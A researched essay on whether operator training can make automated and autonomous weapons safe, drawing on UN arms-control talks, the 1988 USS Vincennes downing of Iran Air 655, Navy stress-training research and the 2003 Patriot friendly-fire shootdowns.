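It took longer to settle which weapons the text would cover. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained on the last evening of the September session that coverage depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A Patriot-type battery has an automatic mode, so it would seem to qualify even when its crew is using another mode. If so, the training recommendations would apply to the same batteries that the US directive exempts from senior review.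 The December version did, however, allow some types of system to be excluded later. In den Bosch also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have selected and a class of targets from which the system selects. The US directive makes a similar distinction between a column of tanks and a model of tank.

The training provisions may have changed after December. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another rolling text from June 2026 and draft reports from July and September, before the final report. The group adopted the final report by consensus in early September, according to the chair's remarks in a later United Nations transcript. Nearly 130 countries agreed to it, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story carried by Geo News. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026)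 said the report did not reflect all the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

| Text | Binding? | Who should get training | Initial or recurring | Fatigue, workload or time to decide | Outside check on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, JSP 936 | Yes, as internal policy | All users of AI, including those who decide to employ it | Until competent, then staff must stay competent; no interval | Not mentioned | General AI assurance from outside the project, mostly inside the ministry |
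| NATO principles | No | No training rule | No training rule | Not mentioned | None |
| Political Declaration | No | People who use military AI or approve its use | Not specified | Not mentioned, though it names automation bias | None |
| UN rolling text, December 2025 | No | Operators and the chain of command | "As applicable" over the weapon's life | Not mentioned, though it names automation bias | None |

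None of the training provisions in the table addresses how a crew performs when tired, for example at four in the morning in the third week of a campaign, so a crew could satisfy all of them by practicing only after a full night's sleep.

### Train the operator or limit the weapon

Governments that rely on training and other internal safeguards tend to think the weapon matters less than how an armed force uses it. The UK Ministry of Defence won't publish a list of acceptable and unacceptable AI systems because it says compliance depends on how a system does something, rather than what it does. It accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it much more likely that the right process would make them acceptable. On this view, a ban would rule out weapons that a well-trained force could use lawfully.

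Australia made a related case in an older statement, the Australian Mission in Geneva's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*. It argued that a ban was premature because states had no agreed definition of the weapons, and that the talks should take more account of how modern militaries exercise control. It added that unpredictable systems "have no military utility". Armies do have reason to reject a battery that shoots at their own aircraft, but a weapon can be predictable enough to be useful in war and still make mistakes that kill people. Patriot was useful enough to deploy in 2003 even though its operators had to watch for false missile tracks.

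Türkiye, a NATO ally, gave a narrower reading just before the September report was adopted, according to the United Nations transcript. Its delegate said that the references to human judgment and control set no new standard beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant direct human control. Under this reading, weapons could still act autonomously within mission parameters that a person had authorized beforehand. Türkiye didn't mention training, but its reading relies mostly on the person who sets those parameters, who would need to know the weapon at least as well as the operator does.

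The case for limiting the weapons themselves starts from the fact that training can't teach an operator what will happen after a launch. The *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. Suppose a well-trained officer correctly decides that the bus is a lawful target and launches a weapon that will search for it. If the soldiers get off before the weapon arrives, the strike will hit civilians even though her decision was sound.

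The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships, because these are much less likely to have become civilian by the time of the strike. It also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because a soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender when the weapon detects him. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which that risk isn't significant. It also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of such weapons. British training cannot safeguard against their use by people who haven't received it.

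These arguments are strong for weapons that search for people or vehicles, but much weaker for the air defense battery. The ICRC's restriction would still let the battery engage missiles and military aircraft in automatic mode, because both are military by nature. The same is true of friendly jets, so the restriction would not protect them, though they are among the most likely to be hit by mistake. Preventing that error still depends on the display, the commander's precautions and an operator who notices in time.

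Most of those who want limits on autonomous weapons also want operator training. The ICRC asked states to keep the July draft's provisions on human judgment and on testing in realistic conditions. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch also wanted to keep the paragraph on human control. The campaign Stop Killer Robots went further on the life-cycle measures, which include training for operators and commanders. In *Box IV* (2026), it asked the Group of Governmental Experts to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" so that the measures would themselves become obligations. In *Australia Drags its Feet on Autonomous Weapons Regulation*, the Australian group SafeGround welcomed a national system of governance but argued that international law also had to set limits. These groups reject leaving each armed force to decide,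 on its own evidence, that its people are trained well enough.

The December text recommended restricting the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. By July the draft no longer included the restriction to military objects, and the ICRC asked for a rule limiting the weapons to targets that are military by nature.

### The review conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, the number of states taking that view had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Midway through the convention's review conference in Geneva, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

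The conference ended on Saturday, November 21, without agreeing to negotiate a legally binding protocol, although a clear majority had backed a proposal to do so by 2028. The fullest account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty. By Thursday evening, brackets marking disagreement surrounded the proposal's operative parts, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". Friday's draft called for a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone could explain. After midnight, the majority settled for an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements, and then for one whose legal force was left open.

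At about two in the morning, the text still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold also blames the United States for helping to weaken the text earlier, but most of the objections he describes from the last night were Russia's.

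States have agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it will contain or whether it will be binding. It could include a training duty, but any one state could block the duty or keep it vague. Løvold concludes that governments serious about limits will have to pursue them outside the convention. A separate treaty wouldn't need Russian or American consent, and it could set a pass standard for crews and require retraining after updates. But Russia and the United States could decline to join, and their operators would then continue to train under national rules.

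## The USS Vincennes in 1988: a trained crew with minutes to decide

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes could probably have met any of these training rules. When the ship left for the Persian Gulf in April 1988, it had the US Navy's top readiness ratings for personnel, equipment and training. On July 3, its crew mistook a climbing airliner for a descending fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

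Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his report and his superiors' comments on it. The ship's computers had recorded the position, altitude and radio signals of the aircraft they tracked, so Fogarty could check the crew's memories against the data. The crew's memories conflicted with the data on the airliner's identification code and altitude, the points that did most to make it look like an attacker.

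### Seven minutes

Iran and Iraq were at war, and both attacked shipping in the Gulf. After Iraq mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, US commanders received revised rules of engagement, which emphasized that they didn't have to be shot at before firing. By the summer of 1988, Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and US intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the July 4 weekend.

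On the morning of July 3, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. Captain Will Rogers headed for the boats at high speed. When some of them closed on his ship, he got permission to engage, and at 10:13 Iranian time the Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes behind schedule.

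| Iranian time | The airliner, in the ship's data | The crew of the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 nautical miles away, just after takeoff | An operator labeled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor looked for the flight in the airline schedule |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sent its first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reported a possible F-14, and the forward gun jammed |
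| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Rogers told his headquarters he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away; an officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers held his fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports of falling altitude reached Rogers, who decided to fire |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet at launch; 8 miles, 13,500 feet at impact | Two missiles left the ship |

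When one gun jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information center, the room where the crew tracks contacts and controls the weapons. Rogers kept his own display on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate threat. Fogarty calculated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to shoot. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

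The airliner never answered the warnings. The ship sent them on a military distress frequency and a civilian one, but Fogarty thought the pilot probably wasn't monitoring the civilian channel, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centers. Even if he was listening, a call to an "unknown aircraft" on a certain course and speed didn't make it clear that he was the one in danger. The ship could have read out the four-digit code that the airliner was transmitting, which its pilot would have recognized. Fogarty later recommended including this code in warnings.

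### What Aegis displayed

Aegis is the Navy's combat system of radar, computers and displays, and US cruisers still relied on it in the Red Sea in 2024. People labeled Flight 655 an F-14. Aegis did not identify it as a civilian aircraft and had no means of doing so, although some recent papers state that it did. Radar operators on the Vincennes couldn't tell an aircraft's size, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

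Aegis had accurate data on the aircraft's course, speed and steady climb. It also had the aircraft's reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that queries an aircraft and marks it as friendly if it answers correctly. IFF Mode II is for military aircraft, while airliners use Mode III. From takeoff to impact, Aegis recorded only Mode III, code 6760, for Flight 655. The code was consistent with an airliner but didn't prove it was one, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III and followed airline routes. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

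Time's *blaming men not machines* summed up the leaked findings in its title, but the displays also made an aircraft's altitude easy to miss. The large screens in front of Rogers showed aircraft as symbols on a map, without their altitude. Someone had to read the altitude on a smaller display, and read it at least twice to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Rogers left those readings to operators, who he thought were better trained to do this. Nobody knows what he and his two senior officers had on their own consoles, because the Navy couldn't recover that data.

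The missiles launched only after Rogers turned a key. This was management by consent, but Rogers consented based on false reports.

### How the crew came to see a fighter

The F-14 report began with a range setting on the separate device the identification supervisor used to query aircraft, which accepted replies only from a chosen distance. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and didn't change the setting for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that morning, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered instead. The device showed Mode II, code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Another operator queried the airliner again and got only Mode III, but the F-14 label stayed on the screen.

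From then on, the crew counted ambiguous facts against the aircraft. It didn't answer, and the ship detected no radar from it, which could mean a fighter had switched its radar off. It was three or four miles from the center of its 20-mile-wide corridor, and Rogers believed airliners kept to the center. It was also heading almost straight for the ship, but the Vincennes had maneuvered to within a mile of the corridor's centerline, so any airliner on that route would have headed toward the ship.

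The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, an operator on the air defense team whose display should have shown a steady climb. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking and feared that the officers, occupied with the gunboats, had forgotten it. He repeated his reports whenever the internal circuit was free, and was reportedly yelling by the end.

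Fogarty also considered simpler explanations. The coordinator might have called out the range, which was falling, and others might have mistaken it for altitude, or he might have confused the two numbers himself. The aircraft's track number had also changed early on. At 10:22 another operator briefly called up the old number, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away. Fogarty found no sign that the ship's data link had confused two tracks, but someone could still have asked about the wrong one.

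These slips would not rule out a role for expectation, because people who are waiting for an attack are more likely to take a stray number as a sign of a dive. Still, scenario fulfillment is a diagnosis made after the fact. The medical team arrived after the hearings, when some of the crew's memories were already unreliable. Several men remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet around the time of the launch, but according to the data, the airliner was at that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it fell.

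Time pressure removed the checks that might have corrected the mistake. The officer advising Rogers on air defense passed on reports that the aircraft was descending without looking at the altitude on his own console. He told investigators he "had no reason to doubt them". Crist thought a quick glance would have shown him that the aircraft was climbing.

About 18 miles away, the crew of the frigate USS Sides tracked the same aircraft. Two of its operators later recalled thinking it was a regular Iran Air flight, even though they had heard the Vincennes call it an F-14. Their commander, David Carlson, decided it was no threat to his ship. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the Sides wasn't fighting gunboats and the aircraft wasn't flying toward it. But its crew, under less pressure, had the information needed to doubt the F-14 label.

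### The investigators and their critics

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft the same way without the F-14 label, because it would still have been unidentified and approaching from a military airfield during a battle. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, he told reporters that Rogers never got the clear evidence he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. That standard required the airliner's crew to show within a few minutes that they weren't hostile, when they didn't know they were being watched.

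Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, and he gave the air defense officer a letter of censure. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, and the defense secretary agreed. If Crowe was right about the errors, a more accurate crew would not have changed the outcome. But Rogers listed the reports of a Mode II code and a falling altitude among his reasons for firing. He had also held his fire at 20 miles because no electronic signal confirmed the threat, so he was evidently weighing what his crew told him. Crist's view seems more plausible, though nobody can know what Rogers would have done with correct reports.

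Iran accused the United States of shooting down the plane deliberately, but the investigation rejected that charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Other critics blamed Rogers for being too aggressive, according to the encyclopedia article *Iran Air Flight 655*. He held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, which suggests he was not eager to shoot at it. The criticism is more persuasive about his pursuit of the gunboats, which took the ship under an airline route and occupied most of his attention. Fogarty accepted that the surface battle was justified, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for the disaster.

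The investigators were American officers judging other American officers, and they had no flight recorder or wreckage from Iran. But their factual findings contradicted the Pentagon's first account. Crowe had told the public that the plane was diving, outside its normal corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty corrected all three points. His reconstruction deserves more trust than the verdict that nobody on the ship was at fault.

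### What the crew had trained for

Before leaving, the crew trained in fleet exercises with simulated attacks by missiles, terrorist aircraft and small boats. The Navy then sent the ship to the Gulf on a few days' notice, so it left one exercise early and missed two others that ships bound for the region normally completed. The crew made up some of the lost time in four days of exercises in the Philippines. In one of these, the crew practiced distinguishing attacking aircraft from ordinary traffic near an American air base.

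The crew was less prepared for airliners. The briefing for ships arriving in the Gulf covered commercial traffic in general but not specific routes or schedules. Headquarters first sent ships the airline timetable on June 28, five days before the shooting. When a sailor on the Vincennes checked it, he didn't find Flight 655. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this to the dark room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's delay.

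Crews in the Gulf had also learned to expect military aircraft. In the month before the shooting, US ships there challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the region every week, but crews had almost no practice at challenging one. By the time the Vincennes sent a warning, its crew had good reason to think the aircraft was military.

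Rogers had also rearranged his team for the Gulf. He moved his best air defense officer to a seat beside him and gave him other duties, including radio reports to headquarters. The officer who took over as anti-air warfare coordinator hadn't finished qualifying for the job, though Rogers had certified him. The tactical information coordinator considered this replacement weak and began to take the lead. Fogarty nevertheless found the crew adequately trained, except for the anti-air warfare coordinator. The case illustrates the weakness of letting a unit certify its own people.

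Training probably contributed to the crew's expectation of an F-14, but the intelligence warnings and the Mode II code contributed more. Exercises may have made the identification easier to accept, because trainees expect an attack. Fogarty recommended that future missile exercises include drones flying like airliners near simulated enemies, or aircraft playing the part of airliners, which suggests that crews weren't already practicing this regularly.

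Better training could well have prevented the first mistake. Someone who knew that the query device didn't follow a moving aircraft would have had reason to doubt the Mode II reading. Fogarty asked the Navy to review how it taught operators to use the device. He also asked it to investigate making the device follow the selected aircraft automatically, and to consider showing altitude on the large screens. These design changes would have been more dependable than training because they wouldn't have required anyone to remember a lesson during a battle.

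### Training for stress

Fogarty recommended research into how stress affects the crews of modern warships. The Navy responded with Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a program that Johnston and Paris trace to the Vincennes and Stark incidents. Green (1994) writes in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* that earlier programs had mostly tried to give commanders more time by processing information faster. TADMUS studied how people make decisions under stress and developed displays as well as training.

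One of the methods it tested was stress exposure training, in which people practice a task under graded stress after learning how stress affects performance and how to cope. Driskell and Johnston, in *Stress Exposure Training*, explain why ordinary practice may not be enough. In an experiment they cite, training under normal conditions improved people's decisions under those conditions but not under time pressure. Their method has three phases:

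1. Trainees learn what stress will feel like, what will happen around them and what they can do about it. An air defense operator might learn that his attention will narrow and that several people will talk at once.
2. They practice the skills they will need, such as refocusing after a distraction, deciding which task comes first and handling two tasks together. Practicing the two separately doesn't seem to help.
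3. They use those skills in simulations that become gradually more stressful. Too much stress too early can interfere with learning, and research suggests that the training works only if trainees experience some success.

The method grew out of stress inoculation training, a therapy for problems such as phobias and anger. Driskell and Mullen (1995), in *Simulation and Training for Stress Environments*, pooled the results of earlier studies and found that the therapy reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress. Relaxation training also reduced anxiety, but its effect on performance was unclear, so calming an operator may not make them more accurate.

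The first phase seems to help on its own. Driskell and Johnston describe an experiment in which people made decisions on a computer under high or normal stress. Beforehand, some received general instructions and others received specific information about the stress to come. Under high stress, those who had the specific information made fewer errors and reported less anxiety.

Team training deals with a different problem, the effect of stress on teamwork. In another experiment that Driskell and Johnston describe, members of three-person teams under stress thought more about their own tasks and less about the team's. In a follow-up, teams learned how stress damages teamwork, practiced giving each other feedback and then worked through a realistic simulation. These teams performed better under stress than untrained teams.

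Green analyzed the experiment most like the Vincennes incident, which took place in a simulated Aegis combat center at the Naval Postgraduate School. Six teams of five students handled ambiguous contacts in the Persian Gulf. Each team completed one low-stress and one high-stress scenario before its training session and two more scenarios after it. Two teams were controls. The other four learned to notice when a teammate was overloaded and to help without being asked. In two of those four, the tactical action officer, who oversees the team, also gave regular summaries of the situation.

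The training improved the teams' performance, but the level of stress had no conclusive effect. The experiment therefore supports the training as a way to improve teamwork, but provides little evidence on whether it protects people from stress. Each group also had only two teams. Fellow students provided some of the ratings and may have known which teams had received the training.

Regular summaries might have helped the crew of the Vincennes or made things worse. They give everyone the same picture of the situation, so people need to speak up only when something doesn't fit. This might have prompted someone to report that the supposed F-14 was climbing and transmitting only Mode III. But the crew already shared a mistaken picture, and repeating it every minute could have made it harder to question.

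Training people to decide quickly poses a similar problem. Johnston, Driskell and Salas found that people trained to consider few options and evaluate information rapidly did better on a realistic task than people trained to be more thorough. Operators with little time have to take shortcuts, but the crew of the Vincennes also settled quickly on one explanation. A useful shortcut would have been to check one fact that could prove that explanation wrong, such as the aircraft's altitude. Johnston and Paris report that critical thinking training was among the methods that improved performance in TADMUS experiments, and it seems the most relevant to the crew's mistake.

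### How far the gains carried over

Trainers can't predict exactly what operators will face, so training is much more valuable if it helps with unfamiliar kinds of stress. *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?* (Driskell, Johnston and Salas, 2001) reports two experiments that tested this. In the first, people performed a task under either noise or time pressure, trained for that stressor, and performed the task again, first under the same stressor and then under the other. In the second, they switched to a different task instead of a different stressor. The improvements carried over to both the new stressor and the new task. Practice alone might explain some of the gain, since the experiments compared people with their own earlier performance. Noise and time pressure in a laboratory are also much milder than combat.

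In *Stress training improves performance during a stressful flight*, McCauley, O'Connor and Warm (2011) tested the effects of stress training in a real aircraft. They randomly assigned 30 people with no flying experience to simulator lessons with or without stress training. The stress-trained group practiced coping techniques while enduring painfully cold water. In a stressful flight afterward, that group flew better than the control group. The benefit carried over from one kind of stress to a quite different one, but the participants were beginners learning basic flying skills, and they were not in combat.

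Skills also fade. Driskell and Mullen found that the benefit of overlearning (continuing to practice a task after mastering it) disappeared after about five or six weeks. They recommended further training every three or four weeks, but noted that physical skills last longer than mental ones. The US directive sets no expiry date for an operator's certificate. Overlearning can also lead people to repeat a practiced response when the situation calls for a different one.

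In *Toward Understanding Development of Team Resilience during Stress Exposure Training*, Johnston and Patton (2022) studied a three-day version of the method with US Army squads. But no experiment can reproduce the fear of dying, because trainees know they are safe. Driskell and Johnston don't think trainers should try to reproduce it fully, since extreme stress leaves trainees little chance of success, and they argue that moderate stress can be realistic enough. These experiments couldn't test whether training under moderate stress prepares people for combat.

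The simulated combat center also left out much of what made the decision on the Vincennes difficult. Participants didn't learn whether the contacts they had fired on were hostile, and no ship or airliner was at risk. No one filled the position of commanding officer, the role Rogers had held.

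## Patriot in Iraq in 2003: two aircraft shot down and the retraining that followed

In Iraq in 2003, the Patriot system misidentified friendly aircraft as incoming missiles, and its crews believed it. They shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. These mistakes began with the computer, unlike on the Vincennes, where the crew misread accurate data. The Army then spent years trying to teach Patriot crews to catch the computer's errors, and its own researchers described the results.

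### The two modes

Each Patriot battery has a van called the engagement control station. Inside, a tactical control officer and an assistant watch the radar picture and control the launchers, while a third soldier handles communications. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries, and its tactical director gives them orders during an air battle.

Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires an operator's consent to fire, while its automatic mode fires unless the operator vetoes it. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight. Hawley, who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the logic of automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly jets don't fly there, and commanders in a nuclear war would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot has to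 pick out missiles in lower and much busier airspace. Hawley calls its automatic logic "brittle", meaning that it performs badly in unusual or ambiguous situations, and complains that it gives operators few chances to influence a decision.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army began using that mode in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to work through each step. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot didn't hit any. According to Hawley, this apparent success made the Army complacent. It kept using automatic mode while it cut crew training and staffed crews with less experienced people.

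According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot's mission in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. It could, however, defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. Kuwait time on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile on their screen, heading straight at them. They queried the track by identification friend or foe (IFF) and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, and the interceptor killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

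The British board of inquiry found many contributing causes, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave the aircrew no warning of it.
- All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes for it.
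- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighboring battery, and they had no wider picture of the airspace.
- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. A jet descending to land met them.
- Planners had set the procedures for flying home without taking account of where the Patriot batteries were.

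The board described the crew as "fully trained" but listed their training as a contributory factor. They had learned to recognize generic threats, but their course had not focused on Iraqi missiles or on spotting false alarms. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

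A service could presumably have certified this crew under the current US directive, but better training might have saved the Tornado. Operators who knew how loose the criteria were, and that friendly jets came home that way, would have had a reason to hold fire a little longer. But the crew believed a missile was about to hit them, so waiting would have seemed to risk their own lives. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. A working IFF was a surer safeguard, since the British board concluded that a reply to the encrypted query would have prevented the engagement.

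Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds, while the British board gives about a minute. The board's figure deserves more weight because it had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, though the two figures may refer to different parts of the engagement. A minute is long enough for a crew to ask another unit about a track, if the radio works and the crew has learned to ask.

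### The F-16

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) gives the date and records no injuries. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported that the crew had left the battery running automatically while they took cover, so nobody was at the console to notice that the computer had misidentified the jet.

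### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before any launch, so they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computer stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk after a mission near Karbala. In Hawley's account, this is what happened on the ground:

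1. Electromagnetic interference caused a Patriot radar to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist.
2. The tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. As the interceptor neared the false track, it turned on its own seeker to look for the missile and found White's jet instead.

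The tactical director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Human factors researchers would call this a loss of mode awareness, or losing track of what the machine is set to do.

Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account, in which one battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and told the command center, which also marked it as one. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for the battery. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the center ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary doesn't explain why so many operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile.

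Hawley's version explains more, and he had studied the inquiry's documents. A short official summary may have described the order to ready the launchers as an order to launch because it had that effect. In either version, operators treated agreement between stations as confirmation. If interference caused the track, the same interference may have produced both reports, in which case the second added no evidence. Crews need to learn to ask where a confirming report comes from, which is harder than learning to wait for one.

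Of the three incidents, this one looks the easiest to prevent by teaching people how the system works. A tactical director who remembered what readying a launcher does in automatic mode would not have given that order. But commanders had adopted the standby arrangement less than two weeks earlier, during the war, so no course at home could have covered it. Operators would have had to understand the modes well enough to work out the danger themselves.

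An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, and Central Command later announced that it would discipline no one. The Air Force began requiring Patriot units to get specific permission for each shot, even in self-defense. Getting permission can take longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive. Iraq fired no more missiles at the units, so this rule was not tested during the war.

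### Two engagements out of 11

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Trusting the computer therefore worked in eight or nine of the 11 engagements, which helps explain why crews did it.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, and Patriot shot down only about one flight in 20,000. A computer that mistakes one flight in 20,000 for a missile will mislabel about two in 41,000. If there are only nine real missiles, nearly one missile label in five will be wrong. Operators need to understand this, because someone who has learned only that the computer almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile will trust the label far too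 much.

The count includes only engagements and leaves out any false tracks that crews recognized and let pass, so it doesn't measure how much the operators contributed. There were also too few engagements for the 18 percent to be a reliable estimate of how often Patriot would hit friendly aircraft in another war.

### What the Army's researchers found

In 2004, Major General Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory why the shootdowns had happened. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train. The team traced the failures to decisions that designers, testers and trainers had made years earlier.

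The team blamed what it called "undisciplined automation". Designers had automated whatever they could and left operators to monitor the system and handle whatever the computer couldn't. They paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train for them. Tests had already shown that the computer misclassified tracks, but this information didn't reach the training courses or the crews' procedures. According to Hawley, officials often dismissed such problems as training issues that somebody could fix later, and mostly nobody did.

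Crews also trusted the system too much, because the Army had encouraged them to. Hawley describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". Users could still believe that the computer would not confuse aircraft with missiles, even though tests had shown that it did.

The Army's board of inquiry criticized training for emphasizing "rote drills" over judgment and considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, explain that the air defense branch taught soldiers to fight air battles much as it taught them to move and set up a battery. But in an air battle, the important track may be one that doesn't fit any drill. Crews who had mastered the routines thought they were ready for combat, and so did their commanders, because evaluations tested the same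 routines.

Training had also narrowed operators' attention. According to a briefing that Government Executive obtained from the Army's lessons-learned center, tactical control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

Hawley was hardly neutral. He had written a paper in 1992 warning the Army about automation, and he reports that one of the inquiry's technical specialists told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". But the British and US Army boards also criticized the training, and the Defense Science Board found that crews had learned to trust the software. The science board gave more weight to equipment than Hawley did, and better training would not have fixed the two faults it identified. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many prewar exercises, and weak data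 links could leave a battery "very much alone".

### Whether the crews were in control

Hawley claims that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. This claim matters for policy because the US directive's flow chart exempts batteries like Patriot from senior review partly on the assumption that somebody supervises them. The three incidents support the claim to different degrees.

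The Patriot crew decided to fire on the Tornado, but they added almost nothing to the computer's analysis, so a battery firing automatically would have hit it too. Their IFF query gave them little new information, because the lack of a reply was already one of the factors the computer had used to classify the aircraft as a missile.

No one was supervising the battery that locked on to the F-16, because its crew had left the console to take cover. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about training, since an expert crew might have done the same under attack.

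Before the F/A-18 was shot down, commanders had noticed the danger of automatic fire and had put the launchers on standby to prevent it. If the launchers had stayed ready, the computer could have fired at the false track without any order. A person ordered the launchers off standby, so the system was partly under human control, but that person misunderstood what the order would do.

A test of Hawley's claim would give the same false tracks to crews with different amounts of training and count how many each crew caught. The wartime record contains no such comparison. The claim would also be circular if any crew that misses an error counts as inadequately trained. Hawley expects mistakes like these to remain possible and calls them "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that a complex system makes inevitable. If he is right about that, good training would reduce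 shootdowns but not end them.

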